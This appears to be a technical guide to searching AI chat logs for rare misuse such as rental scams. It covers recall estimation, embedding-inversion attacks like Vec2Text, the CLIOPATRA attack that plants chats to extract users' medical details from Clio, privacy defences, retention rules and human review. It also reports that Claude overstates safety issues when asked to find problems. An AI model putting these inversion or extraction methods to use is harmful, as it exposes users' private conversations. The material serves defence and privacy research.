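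Planted cases tend to be easy to find, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. If the search finds only 2 of 50 planted rental scams in Portuguese, it is probably missing real ones too, but it may still miss real ones even if it finds 48.

### Comparing two searches

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Suppose the similarity search finds 600 scams and a separate keyword search finds 300, of which 180 are on both lists. The keyword search has found 180 of the 600, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all scams, there must be 1,000. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

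N̂ = n₁n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases the two searches found, and m is the number both found. The similarity search's estimated recall is m/n₂, or 180/300 = 60%. Together, the searches found 720 different scams, so about 280 have not been found.

The estimate assumes that a case found by one search is no more or less likely to be found by the other. This fails if some cases are easy for both. Suppose the similarity search again finds 90% of the 500 scams with familiar stories and 30% of the rest, while the keyword search finds 50% and 10%. The searches still find 600 and 300 scams, but now have 240 in common (225 with familiar stories and 15 others). The estimated total falls to 750, and the similarity search's recall appears to be 80% instead of 60%. The company would think it had missed 90 scams when it had missed 340.

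The estimate can instead be too high if the searches tend to find different cases. If one covered mostly English conversations and the other mostly Portuguese, they might have only 90 scams in common, and the estimate would be 2,000.

The usual margin of error gives no warning of either problem. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, give a version of the estimate for small samples, together with its variance:

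N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Var(N̂) = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

With 180 shared cases, the 95% interval is about 922 to 1,075. With 240, it is 717 to 782, which is less than half as wide and excludes the true total. Greater overlap makes the estimate look more precise, even when the searches overlap because they miss the same kinds of cases.

Spoor and colleagues used the method to check searches for clinical trials in a diabetes journal. They compared a database search with reading through the journal by hand, and estimated that there were 160 trials, 2 of which both searches had missed. It is fairly plausible that the two searches missed articles independently, because the database search missed badly indexed articles and the hand search missed articles through human error.

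Splitting the cases by type can remove some of the dependence. In the scam example, the estimate is 450 × 250 / 225 = 500 for familiar stories and 150 × 50 / 15 = 500 for unfamiliar ones, which gives the correct total of 1,000. But the estimate for unfamiliar stories is uncertain by about 180 either way because the searches share only 15 of those cases. The company also has to know which differences matter, and no split will reveal a kind of scam that neither search can find.

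Another option is to assume a limit on the dependence instead of assuming there is none. For two searches,

missed cases = ω × (found only by the first) × (found only by the second) / (found by both)

Here ω is the odds ratio between the searches, which is 1 if they are independent and above 1 if they tend to find the same cases. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) builds intervals from limits on ω. With 240 shared scams, letting ω range from ¼ to 4 gives totals from about 680 to 1,020. The true value of ω in the example is 3.8, so this range just includes the correct total. The company cannot learn the right limits from the overlap.

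### Using three or more searches

A third search gives some information about dependence. Suppose the company also examines other conversations from accounts that banks have reported. This account search finds 40% of the scams with familiar stories and 20% of the rest, for a total of 300. The expected results are as follows.

| Found by | Scams |
|---|---|
| Similarity search only | 243 |
| Keyword search only | 43 |
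| Account search only | 73 |
| Similarity and keyword | 147 |
| Similarity and account | 117 |
| Keyword and account | 17 |
| All three | 93 |

A log-linear model describes these counts with a term for each search and terms for the dependence between searches. The usual assumption is that the odds ratio between any two searches is the same among cases that the third found and cases that it missed. With three searches, the number of missed cases is then

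n₀ = (n₁ × n₂ × n₃ × n₁₂₃) / (n₁₂ × n₁₃ × n₂₃)

where n₁₂, for example, counts the cases found by searches 1 and 2 but not 3. This gives 243 missed scams, close to the true 267, and a total of 976 instead of 750.

The example works well partly because the searches are independent within each type of scam. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that models can fit the observed counts equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. Nobody can test the assumption that connects the observed cases to the missed ones. The paper recommends giving no estimate if no such assumption seems justified. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) instead lets the odds ratios differ by up to a chosen factor and shows how far the total could move.

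The choice of model can change the estimate considerably. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two models applied to the same literature searches. They estimated 82 and 127 missing articles for one medical review, and 140 and 188 for another.

### The Chao lower bound

Chao's estimator uses only the number of cases found exactly once, f₁, and exactly twice, f₂. The estimated number of missed cases is

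f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂)

If many cases turned up once and few turned up twice, there are probably many more that no search found.

To see why this is a lower bound, suppose the number of searches that find case i follows a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢ. The expected values of f₀, f₁ and 2f₂ are then the sums over all cases of e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ), respectively. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most the product of the other two, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂) in expectation. The two are equal if all cases are equally easy to find; otherwise, the formula underestimates how many cases are missing.

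Bron and colleagues applied this to document review, using four different classifiers and a random sampler, each with its own list of documents, in place of several human reviewers. In one collection, 40 relevant documents were on one list, 33 on two, 17 on three and 2 on four. From these 92 documents, the estimated total is 92 + 40²/(2 × 33) ≈ 116. The true total was 120.

The Poisson assumption makes sense only if each search has a small chance of finding any given case. When two searches each find a large share of the cases, the formula's "lower bound" can be far too high. For the two independent searches that shared 180 scams, f₁ is 540 and f₂ is 180, so the formula gives 810 missed scams when there are only 280.

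### How the estimates performed

Bron and colleagues ran 2,820 simulated reviews on 94 collections, with a target recall of 95%. When they stopped as soon as Chao's estimate indicated that they had reached the target, only 10% of runs had reached it, and average recall was 84%. When they waited until the upper end of the 95% interval also indicated this, 70% of runs had reached the target, and average recall was 96%. The interval was still too optimistic as a stopping rule, perhaps partly because they checked it after every ten documents.

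Estimates of the number of defects found in software inspections have had similar problems. Briand and colleagues used records from NASA professionals who had independently checked eight requirements documents for defects. For every possible group of inspectors, they compared the estimated number of defects with the known number. The typical estimate was too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the typical error of the best methods was 5% to 16%. Chao's estimators had less bias but sometimes gave totals several times too high.

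Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates. They attribute these to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried to correct estimates using the errors from earlier inspections, and found theoretical limits to this approach, which it confirmed with data. A company that corrects its scam estimate using an earlier search for extremist content should expect the same problem, since the two searches may overlap for different reasons.

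### Finding more independent searches

Two searches from the same seeds with different embedding models are a poor choice for capture–recapture because they will probably miss the same unfamiliar stories. A judge that reads the whole log doesn't depend on seeds, but obvious scams are easy for it to find too. If the same judge screens the candidates from both searches, it may reject the same disguised scams from both lists, and the estimate will leave them out.

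User reports come closer to being independent of the similarity search, because they depend on whether a victim noticed the scam and was willing to complain, and much less on how the scammer talked to the assistant. But clumsy scams are probably easier both to notice and to find by similarity. The company should decide in advance which reports to use as seeds and which to keep for testing.

Outside researchers can collect scam messages from victims, forums or the police without seeing the log. The company can then search the log for the conversations that produced them. These examples don't depend on the company's assumptions about what a scam looks like, though researchers may prefer striking ones. The company can match a message to a conversation only if the scammer didn't change it much.

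Random audits are the only one of these sources that is independent by design, because every record has the same chance of selection regardless of which cases the similarity search favours. But scams are so rare that an audit requires most of the labelling these checks were meant to avoid. Auditing every conversation from accounts named in banks' fraud reports would find many more scams per label, but would measure recall only for the kinds of scammer that banks catch.

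## What vectors reveal and how a search can protect privacy

The company in the example stores a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of 100 million conversations, nearly all of them innocent. The numbers mean nothing to a person reading them, but an attacker can often turn them back into much of the original text. Even if the company deleted the text and searched only the vectors, it could still expose the people in those conversations.

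### Recovering text from a vector

This attack is called embedding inversion. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built a system for it called Vec2Text, which works in a loop:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and vectors reads the stolen vector and guesses the text.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced the stolen vector.
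3. A second language model reads the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two vectors match.

In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about a German artist. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong date and town of birth, and its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the original text's vector. The third guess differed from the original only by a comma, and the fourth matched it exactly.

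In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried the same method on newer commercial models, with at most five corrections per text. The table shows how often each team recovered the whole text.

| Tested by | Embedding model | Text | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | clinical notes, 32 tokens | 26% |
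| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI's ada-002 | web passages, about 32 tokens | 61% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI's ada-002 | web passages, about 81 tokens | 8% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | health requests, 60–80 characters | 47% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | general requests, 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral's mistral-embed | health requests, 60–80 characters | 32% |

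An attacker doesn't need to recover a text exactly to learn private details from it. Morris and colleagues recovered only 26% of the clinical notes word for word, but they recovered 89% of the patients' full names, which had been invented and inserted for the test. For the 81-token passages, the F1 score for individual words was still 84%.

Longer texts are harder to recover from their vectors, and Morris and colleagues tested none above 128 tokens. One vector for a 2,000-token conversation would probably reveal its subject and perhaps some names, but little of its wording. Splitting conversations into turns helps a search find one bad turn, but it also produces short texts, which are the easiest to recover. A 20-word summary is also easy to recover from its vector, but the vector can reveal only what the summary contains.

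Later attacks need less preparation. Vec2Text requires training on millions of pairs of texts and vectors for each embedding model. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) instead had a language model propose one word after another and kept the versions whose vectors came closest to the target. This took 30 seconds per email on one graphics processor. The results were garbled, but GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of them leaked something about the original email. That is a loose standard, though one reconstruction preserved the news of someone's promotion and their new title. The word-level F1 score stayed around 50% for texts of 16 to 128 tokens.

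Both methods need access to the embedding model. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that an attacker can succeed without that access, so a company can't rely on keeping its model secret. They trained a network to translate vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one, without any texts embedded by both models. Training rewards translations that look like real vectors from the known model, preserve the distances between texts, and return to the original vectors when translated back.

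Ordinary inversion of the translated vectors extracted some information from up to 80% of 50 emails, depending on the pair of models. Training on about 50,000 stolen vectors worked nearly as well as training on a million, and the example log has 100 million. The translations were much less accurate for medical records, which differed most from the training data.

### Noise and other defences

The usual defence is to add a small random number to each number in a vector. Let x be a record's vector and q a query, both of length 1, and let z be the noise, with a standard deviation of σ in each position. The similarity becomes

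q · (x + z) = q · x + q · z

Because q has length 1, the last term also has a standard deviation of σ. With σ = 0.01 and 1,024 numbers, the noise moves the vector by about 0.32 but changes its similarity to any one query by only about 0.01. Noise seemed promising because it disturbs the whole vector, which an attacker needs, much more than the individual similarities used in a search.

In the earlier bell-curve example, about 30 innocent conversations scored above 0.8 against a seed. That number rises to about 33 with σ = 0.01 and to about 20,000 with σ = 0.1, which would make a scam that scores 0.8 hard to find.

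Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern in real searches. Noise of 0.01 lowered search quality by about 2% and cut Vec2Text's BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences, to 13% of its original value. Noise of 0.1 made the search useless.

However, that test used an attacker who had not prepared for noise. Zhang and colleagues' method worked about as well with noise of 0.01 as with almost none. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why Vec2Text fails. If the attacker can only use an embedding service that adds noise, the vector for each guess has its own noise, so the correction step compares two noisy vectors. Wang, Cui and colleagues trained a network to clean the vectors first, without using any clean vectors for training.

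With noise of 0.01, this raised the BLEU score from 0.19 to 0.49, compared with 0.63 without noise. On a collection of toxic prompts, the BLEU score was 0.72 and the word-level F1 score was 89%. A misuse log may therefore be among the easier logs to recover.

Other defences leave the search results unchanged but depend on a secret. The company can rotate all vectors by the same secret matrix, which preserves the similarities between them. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) describes a test of this on 500 vectors that a database had marked as deleted but had not erased from its graph index. The rotation reduced the overlap between recovered and original text from 0.21 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the matrix was on the same server, where an attacker could take it too, and using it to reverse the rotation brought the overlap back to 0.22. Jha and colleagues' method uses only the geometry of the vectors,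 so it might work on rotated vectors even without the matrix. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions multiplying every vector by a secret number, but an attacker can undo this by rescaling the vectors to length 1.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes adding more noise to the dimensions that carry a chosen sensitive subject and less to the rest. This could hide medical details during a search for scams. Hiding details about money troubles or false identities would not help, because the search relies on those details.

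One defence has held up so far. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) describes a system that produces one averaged vector for every four tokens and adds noise. A zero-shot attack on it recovered no meaningful wording. However, the system was built to run a language model, and a log search would need 500 such vectors per conversation. An attack designed for this defence might also recover more, as happened with ordinary noise. For now, the company should protect its vectors as strictly as the conversations.

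### Clio and minimum cluster sizes

If even vectors expose people, the company can restrict what the system outputs. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, shows analysts descriptions of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of protection. First, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Second, the system embeds and clusters the summaries, then drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Third, a model describes each remaining cluster, again leaving out private details. Fourth, another model removes any description that still contains private information.

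On 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from published clusters and could not. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

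*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a worse result from a local copy of Clio, with synthetic chats as the targets. An outsider who planted chats and already knew a few facts about a user could extract that user's medical history from the cluster descriptions in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical, because the planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. The two tests are compatible because the Imperial College team worked only from published data, but they show that Clio's safety depends on what an attacker is able to do.

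Minimum cluster sizes protect people by hiding rare conversations, including the scams. Anthropic's outside partners each studied about 250,000 conversations. A sample of that size from the example log would contain two or three scams, far below a minimum of, say, 50. In a run on the whole log, the 150 rental scams would exceed the minimum only if they formed their own cluster. With 5,000 clusters, the average cluster would hold 20,000 conversations. The rental scams would make up less than 1% of a cluster that size, and its description would be about ordinary rent payments.

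Lowering the minimum group size to one would reveal the scams, but also every unusual medical question and family secret in the log. A size rule can't separate rare misuse from rare private problems, so Anthropic drops the minimum sizes and the final audit when it uses Clio for safety. Those results can be linked to accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff may see them.

### Why differential privacy rules out finding one case

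Clio's protections rest on tests, which can't cover every future attack. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can affect what a procedure publishes. Let D and D′ be two logs that differ only in one person's records, and let S be any set of possible outputs. A procedure A is differentially private if

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. δ is a small allowance for failure, normally set well below one divided by the number of people. The guarantee holds whatever else the log contains, including chats planted by an attacker.

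To see the conflict with a search for scams, assume that each person has one conversation. Take two logs that are identical except that one person's conversation is a scam in the first and a request for a recipe in the second. Let r be the chance that the search flags this person in the first log and f the chance in the second. The definition requires r ≤ e^ε × f + δ, so

f ≥ (r − δ) / e^ε

The same argument applies to every innocent person in the log. With ε = 1, a search that flags 60% of scams must also flag at least 22% of innocent conversations, or about 22 million people. Reducing false alarms to one in 10,000 innocent conversations at the same detection rate would require an ε of at least 8.7. At that level, one person's conversation could make an output 6,000 times as likely, which gives that person very little protection.

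Printing the conversation is even harder to reconcile with the definition. If the record isn't in the log, the search can't return it, so f is zero and r can be at most δ. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the investigators want an output that depends on one person's record, which differential privacy forbids.

### Private counts and Urania

Totals are compatible with differential privacy because one person barely changes them. If each person can change a count by at most one, the company can publish

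true count + random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε

using noise from the Laplace distribution, whose probability density changes by at most a factor of e^ε when the count changes by one. With ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4. The company could therefore publish its 600 confirmed scams almost exactly, but readers could not tell a count of one from a count of zero.

The noise has to grow with the number of conversations one person can contribute. If a scammer could contribute up to 300, the standard deviation of the noise would be over 400, so it is better to count accounts than conversations.

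Repeated counts also use up the privacy allowance. Suppose the company publishes weekly totals for a year with an overall ε of 1, and the same account can appear every week. The noise in each total would have a standard deviation of about 74, while the average week has 12 confirmed scams. Counting each account only in the week of its first scam lowers the standard deviation to about 3, which is small enough for a large rise to be visible.

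Google's *Urania* applies differential privacy to descriptions like Clio's. According to *SHIP* (2026), which describes a newer method with the same aim, Urania clusters the conversations privately, adds noise to each cluster's size and to the counts of its extracted keywords, and selects the most common keywords. Each cluster's published summary draws on those keywords, so a word that only a few people used is unlikely to appear in it.

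Google has used Urania to study what people ask its image generator, Nano Banana, to make. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Urania leaked very little in a test of whether someone could tell if a particular conversation was in the data. Evaluators also preferred its summaries to ones written without the privacy guarantee.

In the scam search, a tool like this might show that conversations about gift cards had doubled in a month. It would drop a payment handle that appears in only five conversations, even though that handle could lead investigators to the sender. The company could use the trend to decide where to search, but it would then have to examine individual records without the tool's privacy guarantee.

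### Searching encrypted data

Encryption addresses the separate risk that whoever runs the server can read the data or the query. Encrypting the disk protects against theft of the disk, but an ordinary server must decrypt the vectors before it can compare them. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Cosine similarity between vectors of length 1 needs only these two operations, so the server can calculate the scores and return them still encrypted.

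Fast indexes are harder to use with encrypted queries. A graph search must work out which neighbour is closer before choosing the next link, and comparing encrypted numbers takes a very large amount of computation. *Holo-NN* (Gipson, 2026) replaces these choices with a single multiplication of a matrix by the encrypted query, which a graphics processor can do quickly.

Some systems hide only the query. *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (2026) describes a way to search 1.39 billion vectors without revealing the query to the server. The user decrypts the scores for broad groups of vectors and chooses which to search next, so the server scores only 65,000 to 110,000 candidates per query. A bank could use such a system to check whether a victim's messages resemble anything in the company's log without showing the company the messages. The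 bank would still learn something about the log from the scores.

Hiding the stored vectors as well would protect them from a cloud provider. *Privacy-Preserving Product-Quantized Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Framework for Large-scale Datasets* (2026) combines encryption with a secure enclave, a part of the processor that the server's operator can't read. The system answered more than 50 queries per second and found over 90% of the ten nearest neighbours.

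That is plenty for a few investigators, but preparing a million vectors took about two hours. At the same rate, the example log would take more than eight days. The server can also still learn something from which parts of the index a search uses.

None of this protects users from the company's own investigators. They hold the key, and the encrypted search gives them much the same list of candidates as an ordinary search would.

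### Showing reviewers less of each conversation

The company can still limit how much its reviewers read. The most private option is to show them only the judge's verdict, perhaps with a category such as "payment demand under a false name". Nobody then reads an innocent person's conversation, but reviewers can't correct the judge's mistakes either. If the judge flags 900 scams and 10,000 innocent conversations, as in the earlier example, reviewers who see only verdicts can't tell them apart, so verdicts alone are unsuitable for banning users.

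Anthropic ran into a milder form of this problem when it let outside researchers use Clio. According to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), errors in Claude's answers were hard to catch because no one could read the conversations behind them. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat's public conversations, but some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude data. The appendix adds that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if asked to name one, and that its cluster descriptions sometimes overstate safety issues. A company that relies on verdicts should at least give the judge a "nothing notable" option.

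As a compromise, reviewers can start with a redacted extract, in which the judge quotes the sentences its verdict depends on and software replaces names, addresses and account numbers. If an extract has 100 tokens and the whole conversation has 2,000, reviewers see 5% of the text. That would be enough to recognize many false alarms, such as a real courier's notice. If the extracts settled nine out of ten of the 10,900 flagged conversations, reviewers would need to open only 1,090 in full.

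Extracts can also mislead. A scammer's letter looks the same whether the user plans to send it or put it in a novel, and the sentence that states the user's purpose may be outside the extract. Redaction can miss identifying details, and it can also remove evidence. If a user called Daniel asks for a message signed "Maria", replacing both names with the same blank hides the false identity. Labels such as "Person A" and "Person B" still show that the names differ. Reviewers should be able to ask for more of the conversation when an extract leaves them unsure, and they should read the whole conversation before the company bans a user.

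The judge's verdicts are most useful for the random sample used to estimate how many scams the search missed, because almost everyone in that sample is innocent. If the judge reads 500,000 conversations and wrongly flags one in 10,000, people need to open only about 50 innocent conversations. The estimate must still account for scams the judge misses.

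## Who may keep, search and read the logs

The searches and estimates described so far assume that the company still has every conversation and may look at it. But it deletes some conversations when users ask, and some business customers forbid it to store theirs. Privacy law also limits what the company can do with the rest.

### How long companies keep conversations

ChatGPT conversations stay in a user's account until the user deletes them. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company then removes them from its systems within 30 days. It can still keep content that led to a ban, anything the law requires it to keep, and copies it has already de-identified and separated from the account for training. A court can also override the policy, as one did in May 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats during the New York Times' lawsuit against it, according to TechRepublic's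 *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*.

Anthropic also removes deleted Claude chats from its systems within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Once human reviewers have read a Gemini chat, Google can keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, according to Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*. The table also covers the APIs that other companies use to build products on these models. Its API entries are based on OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

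| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | longer if needed for safety or legal reasons |
| OpenAI API | up to 30 days | longer if needed to prevent harm or comply with the law |
| Claude, consumer plans | until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
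| Claude API | up to 30 days | text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Gemini apps | up to 72 hours if the user turns off activity saving | up to 3 years after human review |

Opting out of training doesn't take a conversation out of a misuse search. OpenAI lists preventing misuse as a purpose separate from training, and it includes monitoring any content on its services. Anthropic can still use flagged chats for safety research and to train its internal safety models, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Microsoft doesn't let Copilot users opt out of all human review. The opt-out may apply to a search for ordinary failures, which is closer to product improvement, so a company should check before it starts.

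A 30-day limit leaves little to search. If the 1,000 scams in the example took place through an API, spread evenly over a year, the company would have only about 82 of them on any given day. If a victim complained after six weeks, the conversation would already be deleted and couldn't be used as a seed. The longer limit for flagged text wouldn't help, because the company's filters missed these scams. The old records that survive are mostly ones a classifier flagged, so testing a search on them will overstate how well it works.

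### Business contracts that bar storage

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies after answering. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models normally stores prompts for up to 30 days but has an option to store none (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately when nobody reviews the content.

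When no text was stored, OpenAI's older safety systems judged each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). This can miss an attack that develops over several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks about remote access in a later conversation. An attacker may also send hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, hoping that one will work.

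Anthropic used this argument to require 30 days of log storage for its most capable models from June 2026, even for customers who had zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the policy, which Anthropic expected to be unpopular and to put business at risk. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the data, or holds the encryption keys if OpenAI stores it, and automated checks send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal.

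Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated monitors analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer's staff for review. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models without log storage, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

These systems may work well for misuse that a provider already knows how to detect, but they make it harder to search from new seeds. The provider would have to run each new query inside every customer's storage, on whatever text is still there. If only the customer's staff read the results, the customer has to tell the provider which warnings were real before the provider can use those cases as seeds for the next round. The provider may also miss a scammer who works through several customers' products.

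### Legal limits on a search

Several rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affect how a company can search old logs, though the regulation does not ban such searches. Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and can't later use it in ways incompatible with them. To decide whether a new use is compatible, Article 6 requires the company to consider how closely the purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the people concerned and any safeguards.

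If the company told its users that it would monitor conversations for fraud, searching for scams fits that purpose, but using the same vectors to find people worried about debt and sell them loans does not. Keeping vectors so that they can answer any later question does not count as a specified purpose.

Article 5 also requires data minimisation, which means using only the data needed for the purpose. A company can follow this by limiting a search to the relevant product and dates, and checking candidates in stages so that people read few of them in full. Measuring recall is harder to reconcile with minimisation, because it requires examining a random sample of conversations that are nearly all harmless.

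A small sample may be harder to justify than a large one. Reading 3,000 random conversations from the example log would intrude on users' privacy and teach reviewers almost nothing about recall, while a sample of 500,000 could answer a useful question. The company should therefore work out what a sample can show before anyone reads it.

Under the storage rule in Article 5, the company can keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The rule doesn't set a number of days, so the company has to choose a period and defend it. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs it. The company can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, which is easier to argue for a confirmed scam than for an innocent conversation that might be useful one day.

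Removing names doesn't end the company's duty to tell people what happens to their data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that a company must inform people before it passes on their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them. Constantin (2026) applies this to chat logs in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, saying the duty begins when the company collects the conversation. A company that may later send candidate conversations to outside reviewers should therefore tell users when it collects them.

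### What deletion has to cover

By the time a user deletes a conversation, a search system may have made several other records from it. The company has to find and delete all of these:

- **The text**, including summaries, extracted features and any sentences that a judge quoted in its verdict.
- **The vector**, because an attacker can often recover much of the text from it.
- **Copies in the index**, including compressed codes and backups. A database may only mark a vector as deleted and leave it in the graph, as in the *Ghost Vectors* test.
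- **The label**, if it can still be linked to a person. "Probable scammer" beside an account number is personal data even with no conversation attached.

A ranking rule can also contain a copy of a seed. The nearest-seed rule stores the seeds' vectors, and a prototype made from only one seed is identical to that seed's vector. If the seed's author has a right to deletion, the company has to rebuild the rule without that seed.

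Outside services add further copies. If the company embeds its log through OpenAI's API, OpenAI may keep the submitted text in its abuse logs for up to 30 days. If the company also stores its index in OpenAI's vector stores, OpenAI keeps each entry for 30 days after the company deletes it. If the company promises users deletion within 30 days but deletes an entry on the last day, a copy would remain until day 60.

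Labels can be kept longer than the text they describe. Anthropic's retention limits allow it to keep classifier scores for up to five years after the flagged conversation is deleted. A long record of scores could help identify repeat offenders, but without the text nobody could check whether an old score was right or reclassify the conversation after a policy change. For measurement, the company could keep the total of 600 confirmed scams and delete the individual labels.

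### Human reviewers and Project Lily

In September 2026, 404 Media's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The report drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. The project aims to improve ChatGPT's answers, for example by making them less flattering. It is separate from OpenAI's safety reviews, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. But any company that has people check the candidates from a similarity search faces the same privacy problem, because those people also read users' conversations.

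The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it first runs the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. The company acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that the filter can miss unusual identifying information and details that matter only in context, especially in short conversations. Contractors also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person may live.

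404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI replied only after the article was published, pointing to a page stating that humans may review content to improve its models. Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old, but someone who works with the prompts told 404 Media that they didn't think users knew their chats might be read.

Consumer accounts allow this use by default. Users can turn it off, but their earlier conversations remain eligible for review. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models, for users who have switched the setting on. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some personalisation projects may see certain personal information.

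In the scam search, the memory summary could help a reviewer decide whether a user is a novelist or a fraudster, but it would also reveal unrelated details about the user. It seems better to withhold it unless the conversation leaves the reviewer unsure.

The search tool needs controls as well. An employee who isn't an assigned reviewer could describe a former partner's illness and look for the matching conversation. Anthropic limits human review of the business data it now stores to a small group of approved staff, and records every access in a log they can't alter. A company could log searches the same way, recording each query, who ran it and the investigation it belongs to.

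### Recall when part of the log is missing

A recall estimate covers only the conversations that the company could search. Suppose the 100 million conversations in the example log are 70% of all conversations. The other 43 million came from customers who bar storage or users who deleted their chats. Let R be the recall within the log, u the share of all conversations that is missing, and k the prevalence in the missing part divided by the prevalence in the log. Recall over all conversations is then

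R × (1 − u) / (1 − u + ku)

The search found 600 of the 1,000 scams in the log, so R is 60%, and u is 30%.

| Prevalence in the missing part | Scams in the missing part | Recall over all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| half that of the log | 214 | 49% |
| same | 429 | 42% |
| 2 times | 857 | 32% |
| 5 times | 2,143 | 19% |
| 10 times | 4,286 | 11% |

If scams are five times as common in the missing conversations as in the log, even a perfect search of the log would find only 32% of all scams. More labels can't correct this, because the missing conversations can't be sampled.

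Whether misusers are overrepresented among users whose chats aren't kept probably depends on the kind of misuse. Anyone can delete a chat, and a careful scammer has more reason to do so than most people. Zero-retention contracts need the provider's approval, so a romance scammer is unlikely to have one. But Anthropic has seen attackers use credentials stolen from business customers, and those attackers would be covered by the customer's storage terms.

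False alarms would make an estimate of k unreliable if the company used a classifier that checks all traffic live and stores only the number of flags. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other conversations. It would flag about 10.9 of every 100,000 conversations in the log. If scams were five times as common in the missing part, it would flag about 14.5 of every 100,000 there. The flag rate would be only a third higher, and a slightly higher false-alarm rate among business users could produce the same difference without any extra scams.

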